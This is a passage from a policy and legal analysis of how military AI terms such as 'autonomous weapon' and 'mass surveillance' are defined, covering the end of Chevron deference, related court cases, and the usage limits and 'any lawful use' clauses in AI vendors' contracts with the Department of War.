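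In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used similar features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and said that others could be acceptable if people kept control of them. An army is unlikely to want a weapon with all five features. A ban based on this definition would leave out almost everything that armies are building, including any drone that a person can stop after launch.

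The third definition comes from UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of experts, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This closely resembles the Pentagon's wording, but the draft adds that a system still counts if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The chair of the talks removed a definition of "lethal" and restored the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some delegations had worried that "identify" would narrow the category, since a weapon might then fall outside it if a person identified the target.

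The table applies these definitions to the test systems. Several of the answers are inferences, since nobody has authority to give official ones.

| System | Pentagon directive | Red Cross | China, 2018 | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Not covered, since the crew can stop it | Covered |
| Drone that attacks any tank it finds after losing its link | Autonomous | Autonomous | Probably not covered, unless it also learns and attacks regardless of target | Covered |
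| Drone that hunts for a scattered formation | Unclear | Probably autonomous | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Model that ranks targets for quick approval | Semi-autonomous at most | Not autonomous | Not covered | Not covered, if the approval counts as intervention |

During the 2026 talks, the chair tried to narrow one of the gaps. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets from a general class still falls within the definition. The definition would therefore cover a drone told to attack any tank in a valley, but it is still unclear how it would apply if a chosen formation broke up.

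None of the four definitions covers the ranking model, although it may affect more strikes than any single drone. Diplomats have instead tried to address token approval through a separate requirement. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

### Two more years of talks

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the main chance to begin negotiating one. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations, and most countries supported work towards a new treaty. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

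Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On November 21 the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it should contain or whether it should be binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed both the United States and Russia for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty.

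For now, each military decides whether its own weapons count as autonomous. Even if a treaty defined the term, the definition would not bind countries that rejected the treaty.

### Should the Pentagon define its own weapons?

The best argument for an internal definition is that the department can correct it. Congress took 18 years to extend the Wiretap Act to data, and a bad statutory definition of autonomous weapons could last as long. A simple ban on machines that select and engage targets would have prohibited the ship's gun, a weapon few people object to. Experts inside the department also know more about how weapons fail than most legislators do.

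The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to advise them. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the process easier to understand without imposing major new limits. That would help a designer who had avoided autonomy because nobody could explain the approval process, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted the process to discourage autonomous weapons.

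Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks and noted that it is valid only for a limited period. It also binds only the Defense Department, so the CIA could use a drone that the Army could not. Attorney General Stone's wiretapping ban had a similar gap. The department that defines autonomous weapons is also in a hurry to buy them. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to begin operating by October 2027. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress about the command's powers, but they wrote in a November memo that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

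The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June presidential memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. Commanders have good reasons to want reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong tank may attack one of their own. But they have less reason to read "appropriate" strictly when doing so would slow them down in a war.

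These objections are more about secrecy and the lack of outside checks than about flexibility itself. The department could keep the power to revise its definition but be required to publish revisions before they take effect, or to explain how it classifies borderline weapons. Some companies have tried to set their own limits through contracts, and a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. Existing duties have a gap at the first step, when a weapon is classified. Congress receives yearly reports on lethal *autonomous* weapons, so if the Army classifies its new drone as semi-autonomous, the committees may never learn that the Army had a choice.

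## When do courts accept an agency's reading of a statute?

The Pentagon can change what its weapons directive means because it wrote the directive, but an agency applying a term Congress wrote has to persuade a judge that its reading is right. That became harder in 2024, when the U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For the previous forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered if the reading was reasonable. Agencies still win most of these cases. In national security, their readings often stand because no judge ever rules on them.

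### Chevron and Brand X

The Clean Air Act required strict permits for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole factory as one source. A company could then add a polluting boiler without the permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group sued, arguing in effect that each boiler was a source.

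In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading of the statute and set out a two-step test. The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the second step required the judge to uphold any "permissible" reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

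Suppose Hart's park rule were a federal statute and a parks agency decided that delivery drones are vehicles. Under *Chevron*, a judge would probably find that Congress had not thought about drones and that the agency's reading was permissible, so drones would be banned. If the next head of the agency decided that drones are not vehicles, the judge would probably have to uphold that reading too.

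The Communications Act puts heavier duties on companies that offer a "telecommunications service", as telephone companies do, than on those that offer an "information service". The Ninth Circuit held in 2000 that cable internet included a telecommunications service. Two years later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified it as an information service only. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court found the word "offer" ambiguous and upheld the FCC's classification. The Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling did not bind the FCC, because a court's reading bound an agency only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, comparing the cable companies to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but denies that it offers delivery.

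The FCC reclassified broadband as a "telecommunications service" in 2015, as an "information service" in 2017, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024, roughly in step with changes of president. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and the 2017 classifications. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, no longer bound by *Chevron*, rejected the 2024 one and held that broadband is an information service. Under *Chevron*, agencies could change their reading of a statute to keep up with technology, but they could also change it when the technology had stayed the same.

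### What Loper Bright ended

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a case about a federal fisheries agency that required some herring boats to pay for the onboard observers who monitored their catch. It was unclear whether the statute allowed the agency to do this.

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguity is often an accident of drafting, so it does not show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve it. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find it. "If it is not the best, it is not permissible," he wrote. The Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but lower courts still had to.

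Justice Elena Kagan thought many of these questions are really about policy, and that an agency with experts and a boss who answers to voters should resolve them. When the Court heard the case, she gave AI as an example of a subject on which Congress can hardly see a week ahead.

Hart's account of the park is closer to Kagan's view than to Roberts's. If a word has a penumbra of cases that logic can't settle, there may be no best meaning in those cases, and someone has to choose. Roberts could answer that judges make such choices in every case that involves no agency, and nobody thinks they should defer to one of the parties. That is a good reason to let judges choose, but a weaker reason to believe that they are finding a best meaning rather than choosing one.

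### What survives

Agencies still have several ways to influence what a statute means.

First, an agency can persuade the court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a judge may give weight to an agency's reading depending on how thoroughly the agency considered it, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. A reading that dates from around the time of the statute counts for more. The Justice Department argued for decades that wiretapping was lawful if nobody "divulged" the results. Its consistency would have counted in its favor under *Skidmore*, but its poor reasoning would have counted against it.

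Judges still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices within an agency's powers. A judge would decide for herself whether "surveillance" includes analysing data, but she would defer much more to the agency on how accurately its model matches phones to homes.

Finally, Congress can delegate authority to an agency by telling it to define a term or "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of that authority and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them. If Congress copied the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute and told the department to apply it, the department would probably keep most of its present control over its meaning.

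Roberts added that *Loper Bright* did not reopen old cases in which courts had upheld agency actions under *Chevron*. Judges disagree about whether this protects only the particular rule a court upheld or also the interpretation behind it, according to *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomed *Chevron*'s end.

A separate doctrine covers an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran seeking back-dated disability benefits disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs read the word "relevant" in its rules. The Supreme Court kept deference for such readings but attached conditions. The regulation must still be genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect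 its considered judgment rather than an argument invented for a lawsuit. The reading also must not take people by surprise.

*Kisor* may not last in its present form, since its logic sits awkwardly beside *Loper Bright*. In a later dispute over the Sentencing Commission's reading of its own guidelines, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that ordering judges to defer could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, though other justices seemed less troubled, as reported in Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*

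Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. An agency that tried to license all large AI models under a decades-old statute would probably fail this test. The doctrine may restrain the military less. When the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the dissenters argued that it does not apply to foreign affairs.

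### Do agencies lose more often now?

The most detailed evidence on *Chevron* in practice comes from the federal appeals courts. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations in published decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited the doctrine. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) studied 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation. The table compares the agencies' win rates in the two studies.

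| How the court decided | 2003–2013 | After *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| Found the statute clear | 39.0% | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Found that the agency had room to choose | 93.8% | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Considered the *Skidmore* factors | 56.0% | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Chose the best reading without using *Skidmore* | 38.5% | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Followed a precedent from the *Chevron* years | Not counted separately | 5 of 5 |
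| All cases | 71% | 52 of 91 (57%) |

An agency still almost always wins once a judge finds that it had room to choose, but judges now find this less often. When they applied the *Chevron* test, they reached its second step for 70% of interpretations. They decided only 18 of the 91 later cases (20%) on the basis of delegated discretion.

Agencies also seem to win more often than before when judges simply look for the best reading of a statute, probably because the mix of cases decided this way has changed. Under *Chevron*, judges who refused to defer may already have doubted the agency's position. Now judges also decide ordinary cases this way, including many that the agency deserves to win.

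Goodwin and Holm compare their 57% with a rate of 77.4% under *Chevron*, but the 77.4% covers only cases in which judges applied the *Chevron* test. The fairer comparison is with the 71% rate for all cases in the earlier study. Even this 14-point drop is uncertain. A random sample of 91 cases would have a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, and these 91 are not a random sample. Craig (2025) found in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months.

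Government lawyers see little change since *Loper Bright*. Lindsay Clayton of the Justice Department called agency win rates "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. Another department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in describing their record favorably.

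*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) covers a much longer period and suggests that the legal test may never have mattered as much as lawyers thought. Stiglitz used language models trained on experts' annotations to classify agency cases among about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often when courts became more deferential after 1937 and again after 1984. Stiglitz points out that judges are too busy to rework most cases, and that those who care about a result can usually reach it under any test.

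Win rates are also hard to interpret because agencies can adapt to how much courts defer. If deference encourages an agency to try bolder readings, it may lose as often as before even though courts are accepting bolder readings than they used to. Agencies may now be doing the reverse, winning cases with readings they would once have thought too cautious. Most major federal rules never reach a court, so any caution would barely affect win rates.

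In October 2026, two advocacy groups disagreed about whether judges had gained too much power. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026) describes a massive transfer of power from the elected branches to the judiciary. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) replies that the data hardly suggest a massive shift towards activism. They could both be right, because a ruling that independently agrees with an agency counts as a win for the agency, even though the judge made the decision and the agency can't later reverse it.

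### Is a cloned voice "artificial"?

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to skip the state's primary. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term.

The FCC asked for comments on AI calls in November 2023 and issued its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), less than three months later. The commissioners concluded unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". They refused to exempt software said to be as good as a live agent. Twenty-six state attorneys general had supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

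When the FCC issued the ruling, many trial judges would have had to follow it. The Hobbs Act allows 60 days to challenge most FCC orders in a federal appeals court. Many courts inferred that if nobody challenged an order, or if the challenge failed, the FCC's reading bound every trial judge in later lawsuits.

The Supreme Court rejected that inference in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A chiropractic clinic had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unwanted advertisements sent by fax. During the suit, the FCC ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through online services, and the trial judge followed that ruling. The justices held, 6 to 3, that trial judges in such suits must interpret the law themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's reading (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). A defendant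 can therefore contest an FCC reading years after the 60 days have run out. *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, considers this consequence.

Courts now disagree about whether a text message is a "call", as the FCC had treated it since 2003. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed with the FCC without deferring to it, reasoning that a call is an attempt to communicate by telephone (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA*, 2026). A month later, a federal judge in Georgia considered the question with "fresh eyes" and decided that "telephone call" means what people understood by it in 1991, before anyone sent text messages (Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker March April 2026*). The Seventh Circuit also held that texts are not "telephone calls" when people sue over breaches of the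 do-not-call rules (Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*). The two appeals courts do not squarely conflict, because they were interpreting different parts of the law, but a company that texts customers in several states can no longer rely on a single answer.

The AI-voice ruling is now open to the same kind of challenge. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects defendants to argue that the cloned voice of a real person is not "artificial". That argument will probably fail. Machines could already synthesize speech in 1991, so even a judge who sticks to the original meaning can find that "artificial voice" covers machine-generated speech. The Ninth Circuit also described the term as including AI-generated sound in 2023, before the FCC did.

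A harder case would be software that changes a call-centre worker's accent as they talk. The customer hears a synthetic voice, but a person is speaking, so the FCC's reason does not apply. Before *McLaughlin*, the FCC could have settled nationally whether the law covers such software. Now its answer would be influential but not binding on courts, and companies would have to wait for the courts to decide.

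### Bump stocks and gun kits

Two gun cases show how much rulings depend on a statute's wording when judges do not defer to the agency. In both, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended an old definition to a product its drafters had not foreseen.

A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder, so that recoil keeps bumping the trigger into a stationary finger. The rifle fires at roughly a machine gun's rate. A gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". ATF had concluded on more than ten occasions that rifles with certain bump stocks did not meet this definition. In 2018 it decided that they did, and ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in.

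In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against ATF. Justice Clarence Thomas took "function of the trigger" to mean what the mechanism does. He explained, with diagrams, that the trigger must reset before each shot, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, took the phrase to mean what the shooter does, which is to pull the trigger once and then only keep pushing the rifle forward.

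*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned kits of parts that buyers can assemble into untraceable "ghost guns". The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and ATF issued a rule in 2022 applying this language to some kits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7 to 2 against a challenge to the whole rule. One person with no experience of a particular kit had turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Justice Gorsuch compared the kits to other things that people call by their finished name before they are assembled, such as a table that comes in a flat box. The Court left open whether the Act also covers less complete kits.

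ATF's reading of "machinegun" failed because the drafters described a mechanism, and an inventor found another with nearly the same result. Its reading of "firearm" succeeded because the drafters also covered things that could easily become weapons. Drafters of a law against AI surveillance would face the same choice. If they banned "facial recognition software", the law could miss a system that identifies people by their walk. A ban on "identifying people remotely" would cover both.

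An agency's consistency also mattered, but only as evidence. ATF had long regulated some unfinished gun parts, but its position on bump stocks contradicted its own earlier letters. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation reads *VanDerStok* as treating an agency's long practice as evidence of a statute's original meaning. That role is narrower than the one *Skidmore* gives to expertise, and it would help agencies least with new technology, where they have no long practice to cite.

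### Criminal statutes

Even under *Chevron*, the government could rarely claim deference for its reading of a criminal statute, such as a gun law that carries a prison sentence. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), a former police officer had bought a pistol for his uncle but stated on a federal form that he was the real buyer. He pointed out that ATF had once considered such purchases lawful. Justice Kagan, who would later defend *Chevron*, upheld his conviction but wrote that ATF's old and new views were both "not relevant at all" because courts interpret criminal laws.

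The rule had exceptions. In 1995 the Supreme Court deferred to the Interior Department's definition of "harm" to an endangered species, although causing such harm can be a crime. Roberts acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that the Court had sent "mixed signals" about deference on statutes with both civil and criminal penalties.

Courts have good reasons not to defer in criminal cases. If a prosecutor's reading bound the judge, the prosecutor could widen the definition of a crime and then charge people under it. People also need fair warning of what is criminal, and under the rule of lenity, judges resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

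ECPA is a criminal statute, and no agency has the power to define its terms, so judges in the email cases did not have to defer to the Justice Department's reading of "intercept." *Loper Bright* therefore changed little about wiretap law. Those judges still reached different answers, so having judges interpret a statute independently does not guarantee that they will agree.

### One ban, three versions

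Suppose Congress passes a ban on "AI surveillance", and the intelligence agency from the earlier example then has its model write the profiles of 100,000 city residents. The agency's lawyers decide that "surveillance" means acquiring information, so that analysing it is allowed. Somehow a resident finds out and gets the question before a judge. The result may depend on which of these laws Congress wrote:

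- No agency may conduct AI surveillance of Americans without a warrant.
- No agency may conduct AI surveillance of Americans without a warrant, as the Attorney General defines that term by regulation.
- Any official who knowingly conducts AI surveillance of Americans without a warrant commits a crime, with up to five years in prison.

Under the version without a definition, the judge looks for the best reading. The agency can point to FISA, where "electronic surveillance" concerns only acquisition. The resident can answer that Congress added the word "AI", and that AI mainly contributes the ability to analyse data at scale. A ban that ignored analysis would give that word little effect. The agency's view gets *Skidmore* weight, which would not be much if its lawyers adopted the view just before the project began. The resident has a good chance of winning. If the case reaches the Supreme Court,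 the Court's reading would bind every agency until Congress changed the law.

Under the delegated version, the resident would probably lose if the Attorney General had already excluded the analysis of lawfully acquired data. The judge would ask whether that definition fell within the power Congress granted and whether the Attorney General had explained it reasonably. A definition that exempted every system now in use would go too far, but excluding one kind of analysis might not. The next Attorney General could reverse the exclusion by giving reasons. This version adapts fastest to new technology, but it lets an official who works for the same president as the agency decide what the ban means.

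The criminal version might cover the least, even though it sounds the toughest. The judge would give the government's view no weight, which helps the resident in principle. But the defendant would be an analyst facing prison, so the rule of lenity would favour the narrower reading, under which writing the profiles is not surveillance. The Justice Department would also have to decide to prosecute an official who had followed the advice of government lawyers. If it never did, no judge would interpret the criminal ban unless Congress also let residents sue.

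### Keeping the last word without deference

*Loper Bright* applies only when a judge decides what a statute means. In national security matters, the government has several ways to prevent such a ruling or reduce its effect.

An agency can present the dispute as a matter of judgment. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could not review the merits of the refusal, which was a prediction about whether he might endanger secrets. It said courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* in cases far removed from security clearances.

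Such a judgment is different from an interpretation, although one decision may involve both. If a statute lets a department exclude a supplier that poses a certain kind of risk, a judge can decide what kinds of risk count but defer to the department on whether a particular supplier poses such a risk. The more broadly the judge reads "risk", the less there is left to review. The Anthropic cases are partly about where interpretation ends and the department's judgment begins.

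The government can also avoid public rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, but it exempts military and foreign affairs functions and matters relating to public contracts. A separate procurement statute restores public comment for some important contracting policies, but not for the terms of an individual deal. The Pentagon can therefore redefine "autonomous weapon" in a directive, or accept a particular meaning of "surveillance" in a contract, without first seeking public comment. These exemptions do not by themselves prevent lawsuits, but opponents have less to challenge when an agency never explains its reading in public.

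The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles many disputes within the executive branch about what the law means. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, and officials who follow them have little reason to fear prosecution. In February 2025, President Trump ordered all executive branch employees to treat his and the Attorney General's legal interpretations as controlling.

Some of the office's opinions are secret. In 2010 it advised the FBI that ECPA allowed phone companies, in some circumstances, to hand over call records voluntarily without legal process. The public learned of the opinion from an inspector general's report. A civil liberties group sued to obtain it, but in 2014 a federal appeals court let the department withhold it. The public therefore could not test the opinion's reasoning, although the opinion interpreted a public statute that courts are supposed to read without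 deference.

Anyone challenging such a reading must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A challenge to Section 702, *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), failed for lack of standing. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who talked to people abroad whom the surveillance was likely to target, but the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that their fears were too speculative. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to avoid using the telephone, but the majority held that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending".

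The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would learn if prosecutors used evidence from Section 702, so somebody would be able to sue. But prosecutors were not telling defendants, and the Justice Department began to do so only later in 2013, after Snowden's leaks. The problem would be worse for residents profiled by an AI model, because most would never be charged and so would never be notified.

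Even a plaintiff with standing can lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from a case about a 1948 bomber crash. Three widows sought the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment on board.

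The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, faced both barriers in its suit over NSA surveillance of internet traffic. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit let the case go ahead because Wikimedia's communications were so numerous and widespread that the NSA had plausibly copied some. In 2021 the same court dismissed it because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, eight years after Wikimedia sued, and no judge had decided whether the surveillance was lawful.

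Companies that deal directly with the government are in a stronger position. A provider that receives a surveillance order knows about it and can object, as the company in the 2022 FISA court case did. A vendor that loses a contract over the meaning of a word knows what happened and can show its losses.

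## Can a vendor make its own definition stick?

A vendor can prohibit a use of its AI by contract without waiting for Congress to define it. But the customer may read the prohibition differently, and a vendor that cannot see what the customer does with the model may never find out. Vendors' contracts with the Department of War also differ widely in wording, even when the companies describe their limits in nearly the same terms.

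### Bans and borrowed laws

In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

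Neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has a settled legal meaning. If profiling counts as surveillance, then profiling 100,000 residents of a city is mass surveillance, but profiling the 300 people who attended a protest may not be. "Lethal autonomous warfare" seems to cover a drone that hunts for tanks on its own. It is less clear whether it covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and it probably doesn't cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

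Anthropic's bans do not depend on what the law forbids. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not planned for when they wrote existing law. A ban that only repeated existing law would have had the same gaps.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it quotes is narrower. It allows the department to use the AI for "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No statute specifically requires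 such control, and the department's weapons directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so the ban may forbid very little.

On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities were the Fourth Amendment, FISA, and several other laws and orders. An agency that bought phone location data and followed the Pentagon's intelligence manual could have argued that its monitoring was constrained.

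After widespread criticism, the two sides added language on March 2 that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. Under this language, the department understands the ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is a substantial improvement, because an agency that had OpenAI's model write the 100,000 profiles from purchased locations would probably break the contract, even if it broke no law.

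The new ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that it forbids only what the law already forbids. But the ban also mentions purchased data, and the department considers buying such data lawful, so on that reading the mention would have almost no effect. A judge would probably prefer a reading that gives the mention some effect. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave more room for argument, since officials already describe much of their collection of Americans' messages as incidental.

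OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but that assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised further doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

### Which day's law?

Both versions of OpenAI's agreement refer to laws and policies that can change. OpenAI says that even if the surveillance and weapons rules change, the department must keep to the earlier standards, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today".

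The published text only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by date, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing and verification. The sentence on human control refers to whatever "Department policy requires", with no date, and the general permission for lawful purposes has no date either. Astral Codex Ten consulted a national security lawyer, who doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

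OpenAI's reading has some legal support, because American courts have long treated the law in force at signing as part of a contract. But parties who want to freeze a rule can add a phrase such as "as in effect on the date of signature", and OpenAI's quoted terms include none. The question became practical in June, when President Trump ordered a revision of the weapons directive. If the new version weakens human control, the department could argue that OpenAI's ban is now weaker too.

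Less is known about Google's and xAI's terms. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work. Google's classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose, according to an April report in The Information, relayed by Reuters. It reportedly adds that the AI is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The oversight condition may apply to both uses or only to weapons. If it applies to both, the department could conduct mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

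| Terms | Do they define the banned use? | Do they depend on existing law? | Do they fix the law at signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two bans | Not in the wording the court quotes | No | Not needed |
| OpenAI, first version | No | Yes | Only the weapons directive has a date |
| OpenAI, March 2 addition | Partly, by giving examples | Partly | No |
| Google, as reported | No | Yes, for the general permission | Unknown |
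| xAI, as reported | No separate ban reported | Yes | Unknown |

### The order to remove vendors' limits

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted to end such differences between vendors. The Department of War (2026) said in a January 9 AI strategy memorandum that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8.

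A standard clause would simplify work for an analyst whose intelligence system combined models from three vendors with three definitions of surveillance. Without one, the analyst would have to follow the strictest definition or work out which model was handling each step. But "lawful" is not a fixed standard either, because the department writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. The same memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The weapons directive is not a statute, though nothing in the memorandum specifically authorizes the board to waive it. If the department permitted a use by waiving its own rule, a vendor with an any-lawful-use clause would have no contractual grounds to object.

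The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, drafted its own clause. It published the first version on March 6, a week after the break with Anthropic, and planned to add it to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

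The rule against refusals went further than Hegseth's order because it covered the model's behaviour as well as the vendor's terms. It would have affected filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The draft also overrode any conflicting terms of service, which Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* calls a reversal of the agency's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

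GSA narrowed its proposal after vendors objected. Its June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under that draft, a vendor could agree with an agency on a narrow job, such as summarizing public comments, without also licensing every other lawful use.

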